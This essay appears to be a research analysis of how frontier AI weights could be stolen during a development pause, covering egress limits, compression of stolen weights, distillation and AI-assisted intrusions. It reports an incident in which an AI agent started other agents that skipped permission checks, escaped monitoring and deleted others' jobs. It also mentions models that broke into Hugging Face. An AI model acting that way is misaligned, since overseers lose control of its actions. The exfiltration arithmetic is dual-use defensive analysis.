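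RAND was less careful about dwell time. It wrote that most advanced persistent threats, meaning skilled intruders such as state groups, "persist for years before discovery", but it cited its own study of how long zero-day flaws last, not how long intruders stay hidden. Mandiant's median of 122 days for espionage suggests that most *detected* spies stay for months.

The ranking also predates AI models that are good at hacking. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and concludes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals. If so, weaker attackers may now be able to use some methods that RAND's experts thought only states could use.

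### What developers said about their security in 2026

Anthropic has said that it can't stop a determined state. It designed its current protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), to stop most non-state attackers, including cybercriminals and corporate spies. According to the February report, they aren't meant to stop state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with similar resources, or insiders with lasting access to systems that process the weights. ASL-3 is close to RAND's SL3 but lacks its protection against well-placed insiders.

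Anthropic's second risk report, published in August, again excluded state attackers with new zero-day attacks from its scope. According to a commentary on the security blog rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company added that no frontier developer is currently secure against such attackers. Anthropic expected this security to become harder to achieve, partly because it is adding computing capacity at providers whose security is uneven. It withheld caveats about six of the ten controls from the public report without saying which six, so the list probably makes the protection look somewhat better than it is.

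According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic doubted in May 2026 that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to test how much extreme security would reduce productivity, and it planned to run models for use in isolated environments "in the near future". The prototypes mostly lacked physical security to match. Anthropic aims to complete most of a long list of security improvements by July 2027, and writes that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

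Google DeepMind uses a scale based on RAND's. In April 2026, for models that people could misuse to cause severe harm, it raised the standard to "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups to RAND's SL2, according to an analysis called *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. An earlier version of the framework reserved Security Level 4 for models that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. Google thinks certain models call for these levels, which doesn't mean that its data centres have reached them.

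OpenAI wrote in August that it required its strictest security for all work involving Astra. Some training and evaluation jobs already met the standard, but a significant number remained paused until engineers could move them to better-protected systems. The company didn't say which of RAND's security levels the standard matched.

### How long the transfer takes

The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, far more than the emails and source code that spies usually steal. An egress limit makes this size an obstacle by capping how much data may leave each day. When Anthropic introduced ASL-3 in May 2025, it expected to eventually set limits so low that even an attacker deep inside its systems would find it "very difficult" to get the weights out before being detected. (The website AI for Less Suffering quotes the announcement.) OpenAI listed egress controls among its defences in December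 2025, according to Particle News' *OpenAI Flags Rising Cyber Risk in Next Models*.

The basic arithmetic is simple. If *p* is the chance of detection on each day of the transfer, then:

T = size of the weights / amount sent per day

chance of finishing undetected = (1 − p)ᵀ

If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the daily chance of detection is 1 percent, a thief who copies 10 gigabytes a day needs 200 days and has about a 13 percent chance of finishing undetected. At 100 gigabytes a day, the transfer takes 20 days and the chance is about 82 percent. The table gives the chance for other values. A daily chance of detection of 0.57 percent corresponds to Mandiant's 122-day median dwell time for espionage.

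| Sent per day | Days needed | p = 0.1% | p = 0.57% | p = 1% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB | 2,000 | 14% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |
| 10 GB | 200 | 82% | 32% | 13% | below 0.1% |
| 100 GB | 20 | 98% | 89% | 82% | 36% |
| 1,000 GB | 2 | 99.8% | 99% | 98% | 90% |

Without an egress limit, a thief who has reached the weights may need only a day or two, and the published dwell times are far longer than that. With a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, the thief has to stay hidden for 200 days *after* reaching them. A long dwell time then becomes a requirement for the theft, and many spies don't last that long. (On Mandiant's figures, only about 13 to 40 percent are still hidden after a year.)

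To keep the thief's chance of success below 1 percent when the daily detection rate is 1 percent, the developer has to stretch the transfer to 458 days by limiting it to about 4.4 gigabytes a day. If the detection rate is 0.57 percent, the limit has to be about 2.5 gigabytes a day. Anthropic's list of controls doesn't include a figure for its limit, so outsiders can't tell which row of the table applies to it.

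The formula treats the daily chance of detection as independent of speed, which is probably wrong. A thief sending 100 gigabytes a day is easier to notice than one sending 10. If ten times the traffic raised the daily chance of detection from 1 to 10 percent, the 20-day theft would succeed about 12 percent of the time, slightly less often than the 200-day theft. Hurrying would then not improve the thief's odds, even if the limit allowed it.

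An egress limit has to cover every copy of the weights and every route out, and it can't stop someone from carrying out a drive. RAND recommended enforcing the limit in hardware at SL4, presumably because an intruder who controls a server might be able to change a limit set in software. If 100 million people each receive ten pages of text a day, the service sends out about 3 terabytes daily, which is more than the size of the model in the example. The developer can't set the total limit below that without cutting off customers, so it also has to make sure that the outgoing data really is the model's answers. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights. Anthropic says the check is meant to detect tampering, but such a check should also make it harder to hide other data among the answers.

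Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. From May 2025 to April 2026, according to rud.is, a setting at Anthropic turned off the filters that block dangerous biological requests in traffic from companies supplying human feedback. The same setting turned off the log of what the filters flagged. If an egress limit failed in the same way for 11 months, a thief would have plenty of time to find out, though this fault did not involve egress limits.

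### Shrinking the weights first

A thief can shorten the transfer by making the file smaller. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that thieves could shrink weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of ability, cutting the transfer time from months to days. Companies already shrink models to run them more cheaply, but usually by a factor of four at most, because the smaller version has to work immediately. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with some extra training, which costs far less than training a model from scratch.

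Brown and colleagues' estimate starts late in the theft. It assumes that the intruder already controls a server running the model and can read the weights, but can't carry anything out of the building and can use only a small part of the server's normal traffic to customers. The model resembles GPT-4. Its 1.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) take up 3.6 terabytes, which the intruder compresses 32-fold. The table gives the transfer times at the highest traffic that Brown and colleagues assume the intruder can use.

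| What the service sends customers | Thief's share per day | Full-size weights | Weights shrunk 32-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.6 GB | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and images | 31 GB | 118 days | 4 days |
| Text, images and voice | 607 GB | 6 days | 4 hours |

The drop from months to days therefore applies to a service that sends images as well as text. With text alone, shrinking the weights cuts the time from more than 16 years to about six months.

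The paper uses a detection chance of only 0.1 percent a day, which implies a median dwell time of 693 days, nearly six times Mandiant's figure for espionage. At that rate, the thief in the text-only case has an 83 percent chance of finishing, compared with 34 percent at the rate implied by Mandiant's median. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the attention that heavier activity may attract and the computing power needed to shrink the weights on the victim's servers, either of which could expose the thief.

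Their experiments used much smaller models than GPT-4. In the main test, they shrank a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15. They call this 16-fold, but it is closer to 14-fold. After extra training to repair the damage, the model scored 54.9 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, compared with 56.5 percent before shrinking. A model with random weights and the same extra training scored 25.6 percent, so the shrunken weights had kept most of what the original had learned. At about 28-fold, the test closest to the 32-fold assumption, the score fell to 48.4 percent.

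The score of a model with 7 billion parameters fell much further, from 70.5 to 61.2 percent at 7-fold and to 48.5 percent at about 11-fold. It had only a twentieth as much repair training, so the larger loss doesn't show that bigger models are harder to shrink. Brown and colleagues suspect that bigger models are easier to shrink. They shrank the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model 160-fold and found that the weights stayed close to the originals, but they didn't run full tests of what the model could still do. The evidence for shrinking a frontier model 100-fold is therefore thin. A smaller factor would still matter a great deal, because a developer has to tighten its egress limit by the same factor to make the transfer take as long as before.

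Brown and colleagues also tested defences. Training a model to make its weights harder to compress increased the compressed file's size by only 3 to 10 percent. They had more success with forensic watermarks, which are hidden labels in the weights that record when and where a copy was made. Adding one to a layer of the model took a tenth of a second, and they could still read the full label after further training. They didn't test whether a thief could deliberately remove it.

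A watermark doesn't prevent theft, and the developer can read it only after getting hold of the stolen copy. If the weights appeared online, the watermark would help investigators work out which server the thief had reached and when. They would have no copy to examine if a government ran the model in secret.

### Known intrusions at AI developers

By early December 2026, no developer or government had publicly confirmed that hackers had stolen a frontier model's weights from a developer's network. However, RAND knew of one irreversible leak of a leading model, and possibly a second. A language model from Meta leaked in 2023, and the leak of one from the French company Mistral became public in January 2024. Both leaks came from copies that the companies had given to outsiders.

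The best-known break-in at a leading developer didn't reach any weights. In early 2023, a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work and took details about the company's technology. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that the hacker didn't get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, and that executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

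The forum breach shows that a foothold in an office network can be valuable by itself. Research ideas are scattered across code, documents and messages, and an employee can give some of them away in a short conversation, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out. An egress limit does little to stop the theft of a few pages of text. A state that wanted a developer's methods could get much of what it needed without accessing the weights.

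In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to several Anthropic models, including the restricted Mythos Preview, which was reachable for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and reported that nobody had accessed weights or customer data, according to rud.is. The contractors could use the model but not copy it, so they lost access once Anthropic acted, whereas someone who had copied the weights in those two weeks would still have them.

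Another incident that rud.is describes involved no intruder. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and the agent started others that skipped permission checks. Anthropic's monitoring covered none of them, and the company found out only because one agent deleted many jobs belonging to other people, probably by mistake. A careful thief would not have left such an obvious sign, so parts of this cluster may have had a daily chance of detection well below the 1 percent in the example.

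The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face included GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's best released model at the time, and a more capable unreleased one, according to Lawfare. Lawfare expected that models anyone can download would soon be capable of similar hacking, which would give AI developers more attackers to keep out.

The absence of a confirmed theft is only moderately reassuring. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) classed the theft of a large model's weights as a critical safety incident, but a developer can report only the thefts it notices. A state that had stolen a model would have good reasons to keep the theft secret and run the model on its own computers. But a company selling a service built on stolen weights would risk being discovered, because the model would probably answer much like the original.

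### Distillation

Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in, by training their own model on its answers. This technique, called distillation, is common and legitimate when the owner of the original model agrees.

On 10 September 2026, Anthropic accused seven Chinese AI developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distilling Claude without permission, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic observed 151 million exchanges between May and July in one campaign, which it attributed to operators affiliated with Alibaba. The developers usually worked through intermediaries that opened thousands of accounts under false identities, and some bought other users' conversations with Claude from resellers.

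RAND included distillation among its 38 attack vectors because its study covered mimicry as well as theft. The difference matters for a pause because a distiller needs the developer to keep answering questions, through systems the developer can monitor. The resulting model is also usually much weaker than the original, as Brown and colleagues note. A thief with the weights has the whole model and no longer needs the developer.

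Anthropic now shortens the visible reasoning in some of Claude's output to make it less useful as training material. In its own tests, this clearly reduced how much a copying model improved at coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. The company described the defence as "not yet highly robust". It also expects that as distillation and other ways of using a model without its safeguards become harder, stealing the weights will become more attractive by comparison.

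## What a long pause changes for intruder and defender

Copying weights may take only days, but an intruder has to reach them first, and that can take more than a year. In September 2023, a group that Google calls UNC6508 and links to China broke into a survey server at a North American medical research institution (Whitsell, McGuiness and Umair, 2026, *Public and Private Medical Community Targeted by China-Nexus Threat Actor*). Three months later, the hackers installed malware that recorded the name and password of everyone who logged in to the server. More than a year after the break-in, they used recorded passwords to take over an administrator's account, apparently because someone had reused a password. They then created an email rule that secretly forwarded messages containing certain words or addresses to a Gmail account. Google saw activity until November 2025, 26 months after the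 break-in.

This case supports the argument about long pauses better than SolarWinds does. The hackers started on a server of little value and ended up reading the institution's email, looking for AI research among other subjects. A six-week pause would have ended before they installed the malware, while a two-year pause could have covered everything up to the takeover of the administrator's account. But Google doesn't explain why the takeover took so long, and the hackers may have had the right password for months before they used it.

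### What months give an intruder

The longer intruders stay, the more chances they have to steal new credentials. The survey-server hackers needed one person with a useful password to log in while they were listening. If the chance of that is 5 percent a month, it rises to about 7 percent over six weeks, 46 percent over a year and 71 percent over two years. Staying longer also lets an intruder replace passwords that have expired, as Volt Typhoon did.

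An intruder can also use the time to map the network. A China-linked group called Fire Ant took over Cisco routers and the servers that check administrators' logins, and used them to capture traffic and collect passwords, according to *China-Linked Fire Ant Hijacks Cisco Routers to Steal Credentials* (The Hacker News, 2026). A hacker with the same access at an AI developer could learn who works with the weights, which machines they use and when the backups run. But mapping takes much less time than it used to. In July 2026, attackers used up to eight AI agents to map 21 Taiwanese government systems and break into at least 85 accounts in four days, according to *Dark models* (Lee, 2026).

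Updates don't always work against an intruder. The malware on the survey server survived upgrades by copying itself into each new version of the software as administrators installed it. A supplier's update can also bring in a new intruder, as Orion's did. The developer can't avoid this by refusing updates for five years, because hackers could then use any flaw published in that time. New flaws may also be getting easier to find. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) describes an operation run partly by Chinese undergraduates, who used Claude to search the software of network appliances and found more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month. The BRICKSTORM intruders hid in the same kinds of device.

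A long pause may help intruders most by making slow theft more worthwhile, because nobody replaces the model while it is being copied. In the earlier example, a thief needs 200 days to send out 2 terabytes. If the developer is still racing and releases a better model every six months, the stolen model is out of date by the time the thief finishes. If it was nine months ahead of the thief's country when the copying began, it would be only about two and a half months ahead at the end. If both countries had paused, it would still be nine months ahead.

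### What months give a defender

A training pause frees engineers, as well as machines that the developer could not otherwise take out of service. It also reduces traffic on the research network, which makes theft easier to detect. Suppose a research cluster normally sends out 5,000 gigabytes a day, and the total typically varies by 500 from one day to the next. A thief taking 10 gigabytes a day would be hard to notice even in a monthly average, which varies by about 500/√30 = 91 gigabytes. If the pause cuts normal traffic to 50 gigabytes a day with a variation of 5, the monthly average varies by only 0.9, and an extra 10 stands out clearly. These figures treat each day's variation as independent, so theft would be somewhat harder to detect in real traffic. Traffic on the public service doesn't fall, because customers keep using it.

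An unauthorised program running on a few hundred chips is also much easier to notice when most of the chips are idle than when thousands of researchers' jobs are competing for them. However, advocates of a pause usually want developers to spend the time on safety research, which also needs chips and access to the strongest models. A developer that switched everyone from capabilities research to safety research would get little of this benefit.

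Threat hunters can use the quieter network to look for rare behaviour. Mandiant recommends ranking authorised users' actions by frequency and examining the outliers. If 300 administrators use a tool every day and one account has used it once, to copy a login server, that use is worth a call to the account's owner. This method can catch an intruder with a valid password, whom a malware scanner would miss.

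Hunters need old logs, so a developer should stop deleting them as soon as the pause begins. But this mostly helps against intruders who arrive later. If spies stay for 393 days on average, with a constant chance of discovery, about 80 percent of those present on the first day of the pause will have entered more than 90 days earlier, and a developer that keeps logs for 90 days will have already deleted the record of their break-in. With the 176-day average implied by Mandiant's espionage median, the figure is about 60 percent.

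Intruders can also interfere with the logs. Fire Ant suppressed data that its victims' security teams relied on, so a developer might keep five years of logs and still find no trace of an intrusion. Mandiant advises sending log entries to a central store immediately, before a hacker can erase them, and setting an alarm for when a machine unexpectedly stops sending them. The alarm can help detect a hacker who blocks every entry, because this leaves a gap in the logs.

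Rebuilding systems from clean copies removes malware that a search has missed, but only if the copies are in fact clean. Several companies found BRICKSTORM malware in old backups. After an intrusion of more than a year, the latest clean backup may be too old to use, in which case engineers have to reinstall the original software and check the data separately. Mandiant recommends doing this in an isolated environment to avoid reinfecting the rebuilt machines. Rebuilding a cluster this way is much less disruptive during a pause, when nobody is training a model on it.

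The developer should reset credentials only after that, and it should reset all of them at once. If it resets one department a week, a hacker with passwords in several departments can use the ones that still work to steal the new ones. The reset has to include the keys that programs use to log in to each other, which no employee types and people easily forget. Even a complete reset leaves some kinds of access untouched. Mandiant has seen attackers issue their own certificates and create administrator accounts that survived password changes. The survey-server hackers' email rule could have kept forwarding messages after everyone had a new password.

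Moving idle weights offline is the most reliable of these measures, because an intruder can't copy a file from a drive in a safe, however many months they spend in the network. A developer can move old models, abandoned experiments and surplus copies offline without a long pause, but not a model that customers or safety researchers are using. The model most worth stealing will therefore probably be the last one moved offline.

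### Whether eviction works

State-sponsored groups usually survive exposure. Greig (2026) reports in *China's 'Fire Ant' campaign used compromised Cisco routers* that the group Sygnia calls Fire Ant overlaps with one that Mandiant had linked to attacks from 2022 to 2024, and that Sygnia has since seen Fire Ant move on to routers and login servers. In November 2026, Zavadovschi reported in *EggStreme Malware* that the developers of the EggStreme malware family had rebuilt it after the security company Bitdefender published research on it in September 2025. A contractor group working for Chinese state clients operated from May 2018 until June 2026, according to Lee. It broke into US Energy Department laboratories and the National Institutes of Health in September 2024, and US authorities seized its scanning and relay sites in August 2026.

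None of this proves that the groups got back into networks from which defenders had removed them. A group can lose all access to one company and carry on elsewhere with new tools. Some intruders did return to or survive in the same victim's network, such as the one who came back after a first clean-up and Weaver Ant, which resisted removal from a telecoms company. Nobody appears to have published how often eviction fails. Failed evictions make better stories than successful ones, so published cases exaggerate the problem, but they also leave out intruders who return and stay hidden.

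Even a perfect eviction wears off, because new intruders arrive. With one break-in every four years and an average stay of 393 days, the average number of spies in the network was 0.27. If the developer removes everyone on the first day, the average number after *t* days is:

0.27 × (1 − e^(−*t*/393))

A perfect clean-up cuts the chance that at least one spy is inside from 24 percent to zero, but the chance climbs back to about 10 percent after six months, 15 percent after one year and 20 percent after two. After five years, the clean-up has made almost no difference. A developer that repeated it every six months would have an average of only 0.05 spies inside. For a long pause, the developer therefore needs a routine it can keep up for years.

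### Break-ins that would happen anyway

Supporters of a pause can correctly point out that the intruder would be there without one. China would not stop hacking US companies if they resumed training, so only the risk that a pause adds should count against it. This rebuts the simplest version of the argument against a pause.

A pause does change what a stolen model is worth. Assume again that the US developer is nine months ahead of its Chinese rivals.

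| Situation | Lead gained by a theft three months in | How long the lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 9 months | About 9 months, unless the thief steals a newer model |
| Only US developers pause | 6 months | About 6 months |
| Both countries pause for two years | 9 months | About 30 months: 21 until the pause ends and 9 afterwards |

By this measure, a pause by one country alone reduces the value of a theft, and a joint pause greatly increases it. But the table understates what hackers can gain during a race, because those with lasting access to a developer that keeps training can also steal each later model. In a joint pause, one theft is enough, so the added risk is largest for hackers who can succeed once but would probably lose their access in doing so.

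All of this measures harm by how far ahead the thief gets. For someone worried mainly about what a stolen model could do, the models' capabilities matter more. After two years without a pause, a thief would get a newer model, which might be able to carry out attacks that today's model can't. With a pause, that model wouldn't exist to be stolen. Lifland and others who want a long pause care mostly about this kind of danger. For them, the risk that racing exposes newer models to theft probably outweighs the drawback that an old model stays valuable for longer during a pause. A government that cares mostly about its lead over China could conclude the opposite from the same numbers.

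### Why an intruder would wait

In Axelrod and Iliev's threshold model, holding back makes sense only if the stakes may be higher later. If no better AI model is coming, a spy who can take the weights should take them now. In that case, a spy who has been inside a paused developer for a year without stealing anything is probably unable to steal the weights, rather than waiting for a better time.

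The reasoning holds for most thieves, but it is less comforting than it sounds, because an intruder can get past some obstacles by waiting. If the survey-server hackers spent a year waiting for one administrator to log in, they were stuck only until that login. A developer protected by that kind of luck has reason to worry about every extra month of a pause, whereas idle weights kept in a safe are as hard to steal on day 1,000 as on day 1.

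A state might also wait for reasons unrelated to better models. If it had signed an agreement to pause, a discovered theft could wreck the deal, so it might hold off on using its access until the deal was failing anyway. It might not yet have enough chips to run the model. Spies also can't be sure that a pause will last. OpenAI's September pause ended after 11 days, and a spy who expected it to be that short would have had good reason to wait for the next model if stealing the current one meant getting caught.

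A developer can't easily conclude that nobody can steal its weights just because it knows of no theft, since it might not have noticed one.

### Thefts that take only days

If an intruder needs only days to steal the model, almost all of a 122-day or 393-day dwell time is irrelevant. Any capable intruder already inside would take it within days, with or without a pause. A five-year pause would then differ from a one-year pause mainly in how many new intruders get in.

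The table compares such a theft with one that takes 200 days. It assumes one break-in every four years and an average stay of 393 days, with a constant chance of discovery. It also assumes every intruder wants the weights and can reach them immediately. That is far too pessimistic, so the comparison matters more than the percentages.

| Length of pause | Theft takes days: new intruders only | Theft takes 200 days: new and existing intruders |
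|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 1% | 0% |
| Six months | 12% | 0% |
| One year | 22% | 21% |
| Two years | 39% | 32% |
| Five years | 71% | 56% |

The middle column leaves out spies already inside, because the pause makes no difference to them. The last column includes them, because they start copying when the pause begins and succeed only if they stay hidden for 200 days.

The objection is right about dwell time but not about length. When thefts are quick, a five-year pause is still much riskier than a one-year pause because more intruders get in. They would also have got in during five years of racing, so the pause adds risk only because what they steal stays useful for longer. When a theft takes 200 days, the risk is zero for the first 199 days and jumps to about 15 percent on day 200, when the spies who were there from the start finish. Dwell statistics are therefore useful when a developer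 has a strict egress limit, which slows thefts and makes the risk of a six-month pause very different from that of a two-year pause.

An egress limit still helps in every row of the table because it slows theft, and 40 percent of the spies in this example don't keep their access for the full 200 days.

### A model that nobody outside can use

A developer may pause after finishing a model but before releasing it, as OpenAI briefly did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Without public access, rivals can't query the model to distil it, so theft is their main way to get it.

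Distillation is done on a large scale. Otto reports that operators affiliated with Alibaba sent Claude nearly 3 million requests a day at their peak, from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, targeting the Opus models. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes only one distillation case involving the more powerful Fable or Mythos-class models. Google has deployed defences meant to make a copying model perform worse, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*. A state that loses access to this cheap and fairly safe method has more reason to try a break-in.

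But an unreleased model is also easier to guard. It doesn't need copies at three cloud providers, and it doesn't send text to millions of customers, so the developer could limit outgoing data far more tightly than a public service could. If 300 researchers each receive 100 pages of answers a day, the total is about 0.09 gigabytes, so the developer could cap outgoing data at 0.1 gigabytes a day. At that rate, sending out 2 terabytes of weights would take 20,000 days, or about 55 years. A thief who could shrink the weights 32-fold would still need 625 days.

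Withholding a model gives intruders more reason to steal it, but it also gives the developer a chance to lock the model down. If the developer does so, the reduced opportunity for theft probably outweighs the added motive. If the developer leaves the model on an ordinary research cluster, intruders have more motive and just as much opportunity.

### Hiding and detection with AI

The dwell times so far all describe intrusions that mostly took place before AI agents became common hacking tools. Based on its 2025 cases, Mandiant did not consider that year's breaches "the direct result of AI". It had seen hackers use AI to do research, write malware and find passwords on compromised machines, but it attributed the vast majority of successful intrusions to ordinary human and organisational failures.

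That judgement may not hold for 2026. By November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers as increasingly moving from simple prompts to teams of autonomous agents. Two weeks earlier, the group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), written with Mandiant, offered advice on defending against "machine-speed intrusions" by hackers using such tools.

Google reported in September 2026 that it suspected UNC6508 of installing an open-weight AI model, which anyone can download and run, inside cloud systems the group had broken into. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) explains that this gives the hackers free computing power and that no AI company can see what they ask the model to do. Detection then depends more on the victim's own monitoring.

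An AI developer's network is full of chips running models, so one more model attracts less attention there than it would at a law firm. Ticong advises tracing any unusual computing use to a known project and owner. This is easier during a pause, when there are fewer projects. The group also has a record of seeking AI research. CyberScoop reports that Google thinks the group's known victims are probably only a fraction of the total. There is no public evidence that the group has broken into a frontier developer.

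An extortion group has already stolen a proprietary model and drug research from a healthcare organisation and threatened to publish both, SiliconANGLE reported. The model was presumably much smaller and less well guarded than a frontier model, but the theft shows that criminals now consider models worth stealing.

Anthropic's September report contains the clearest evidence that AI could help spies stay hidden. It describes a Russian espionage operation that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, the group that the US government holds responsible for SolarWinds. The hackers had AI agents test their malware against security products and keep changing it until none recognised it. Some of the malware also stopped victims' machines from receiving security updates. When defenders learned to recognise a tool, they used to gain time because the attacker had to build another. Anthropic concludes that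 AI has, "at least in theory", "inverted the cost back onto defenders".

The rebuilt malware evades tools that recognize malware by its appearance, but a spy still has to act, for example by logging in at odd hours or copying a server. The Russian group also used AI to register its own devices in victims' systems, which would matter to a developer that allows only approved devices to access its model weights. FireEye caught the SolarWinds hackers because its staff questioned that kind of registration. An attentive security team can still catch such registrations, however many times the attacker rewrites the malware.

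AI is also making thefts faster. Anthropic describes criminals who went from first access to bulk data theft at a software company within hours, and others who used one stolen developer token to take full control of a cloud environment in about three hours. At a technology provider, the thieves took more than a terabyte, roughly the size of a large model's weights. *Chinese Hackers Are Putting AI On Networks They Breach* (International Business Times, 2026) describes hackers who planned and ran a campaign in under six hours that collected more than 23,800 passwords, keys and other secrets. *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Microsoft linked an AI hacking tool to a break-in at an internet provider, where the intruder planted backdoors on three servers within 13 minutes. None of these victims was guarding anything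 like frontier weights, and the accounts don't include companies that stopped such attacks.

There is much less evidence about how AI helps defenders. Mandiant calls AI a "force multiplier" for security teams but gives no figure for how much sooner they find intruders with it. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how AI affects the dwell time of spies. Victims found a larger share of intrusions themselves in 2025 than in 2024, and AI may have contributed, but so may many other things. A long pause would be a good time for a developer to measure the effect on its own network, by hiring testers to imitate a patient spy and timing how long its security team takes to find them with and without the AI tools.

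If AI doubled the number of successful break-ins and also let defenders find spies twice as fast, the average number of spies inside would stay at 0.27, because twice as many would arrive and each would stay half as long. Published dwell times would halve, so the defenders would appear to be winning. But if a theft takes only days, the chance of one during a two-year pause would rise from 39 to 63 percent in the pessimistic example above. Lee cites a report that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attack volume after they began using open models. The report counts attacks, not successes, so the increase in successful break-ins could be much smaller.

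Past dwell times are therefore a poor forecast for a pause that starts in 2027. The median across all intrusions will probably fall as criminals work faster. The dwell times that matter for slow thefts are those of skilled spies, and these could get longer or shorter.

### Pauses of two weeks, six months, two years and five years

The table assumes a capable state, a 2-terabyte model and, where it mentions slow copying, a limit of 10 gigabytes a day on outgoing data. The defender's column is less certain than the intruder's because developers rarely publish how long security improvements take. The best available guide is Anthropic's list of planned improvements, most of which it aims to finish by July 2027.

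| Length of pause | What an intruder could plausibly do | What a defender could finish | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | Steal weights already within reach, if nothing limits the transfer. With the limit, copy about 7 percent of the model | New network barriers, fewer standing privileges, longer log retention and a first hunt | Intruder: thefts within hours that Anthropic describes. Defender: OpenAI's two-week pause, when many jobs still had to move to better-protected systems |
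| Six months | Install custom malware and collect passwords. Copy about 91 percent of the full-size model, or all of a compressed one | Rebuilt research systems, one complete credential reset and idle weights offline | Intruder: UNC6508's malware after three months, and Brown and colleagues' compression tests on smaller models. Defender: mostly judgement |
| Two years | Get from a minor server to an administrator's account. Finish a 200-day copy. Tamper with a supplier's software | Repeated hunts and clean-ups, most improvements now planned, and perhaps isolated networks for some models | Intruder: Whitsell and colleagues on UNC6508, and SolarWinds. Defender: Anthropic's plans and its doubts about isolation |
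| Five years | Break in again after eviction, with new tools. Keep a foothold on equipment that nobody monitors | Replacement of most hardware, and data centres designed around protecting weights | Intruder: Volt Typhoon's stays at some victims, and the contractor group active for eight years that Lee describes. Defender: no direct evidence |
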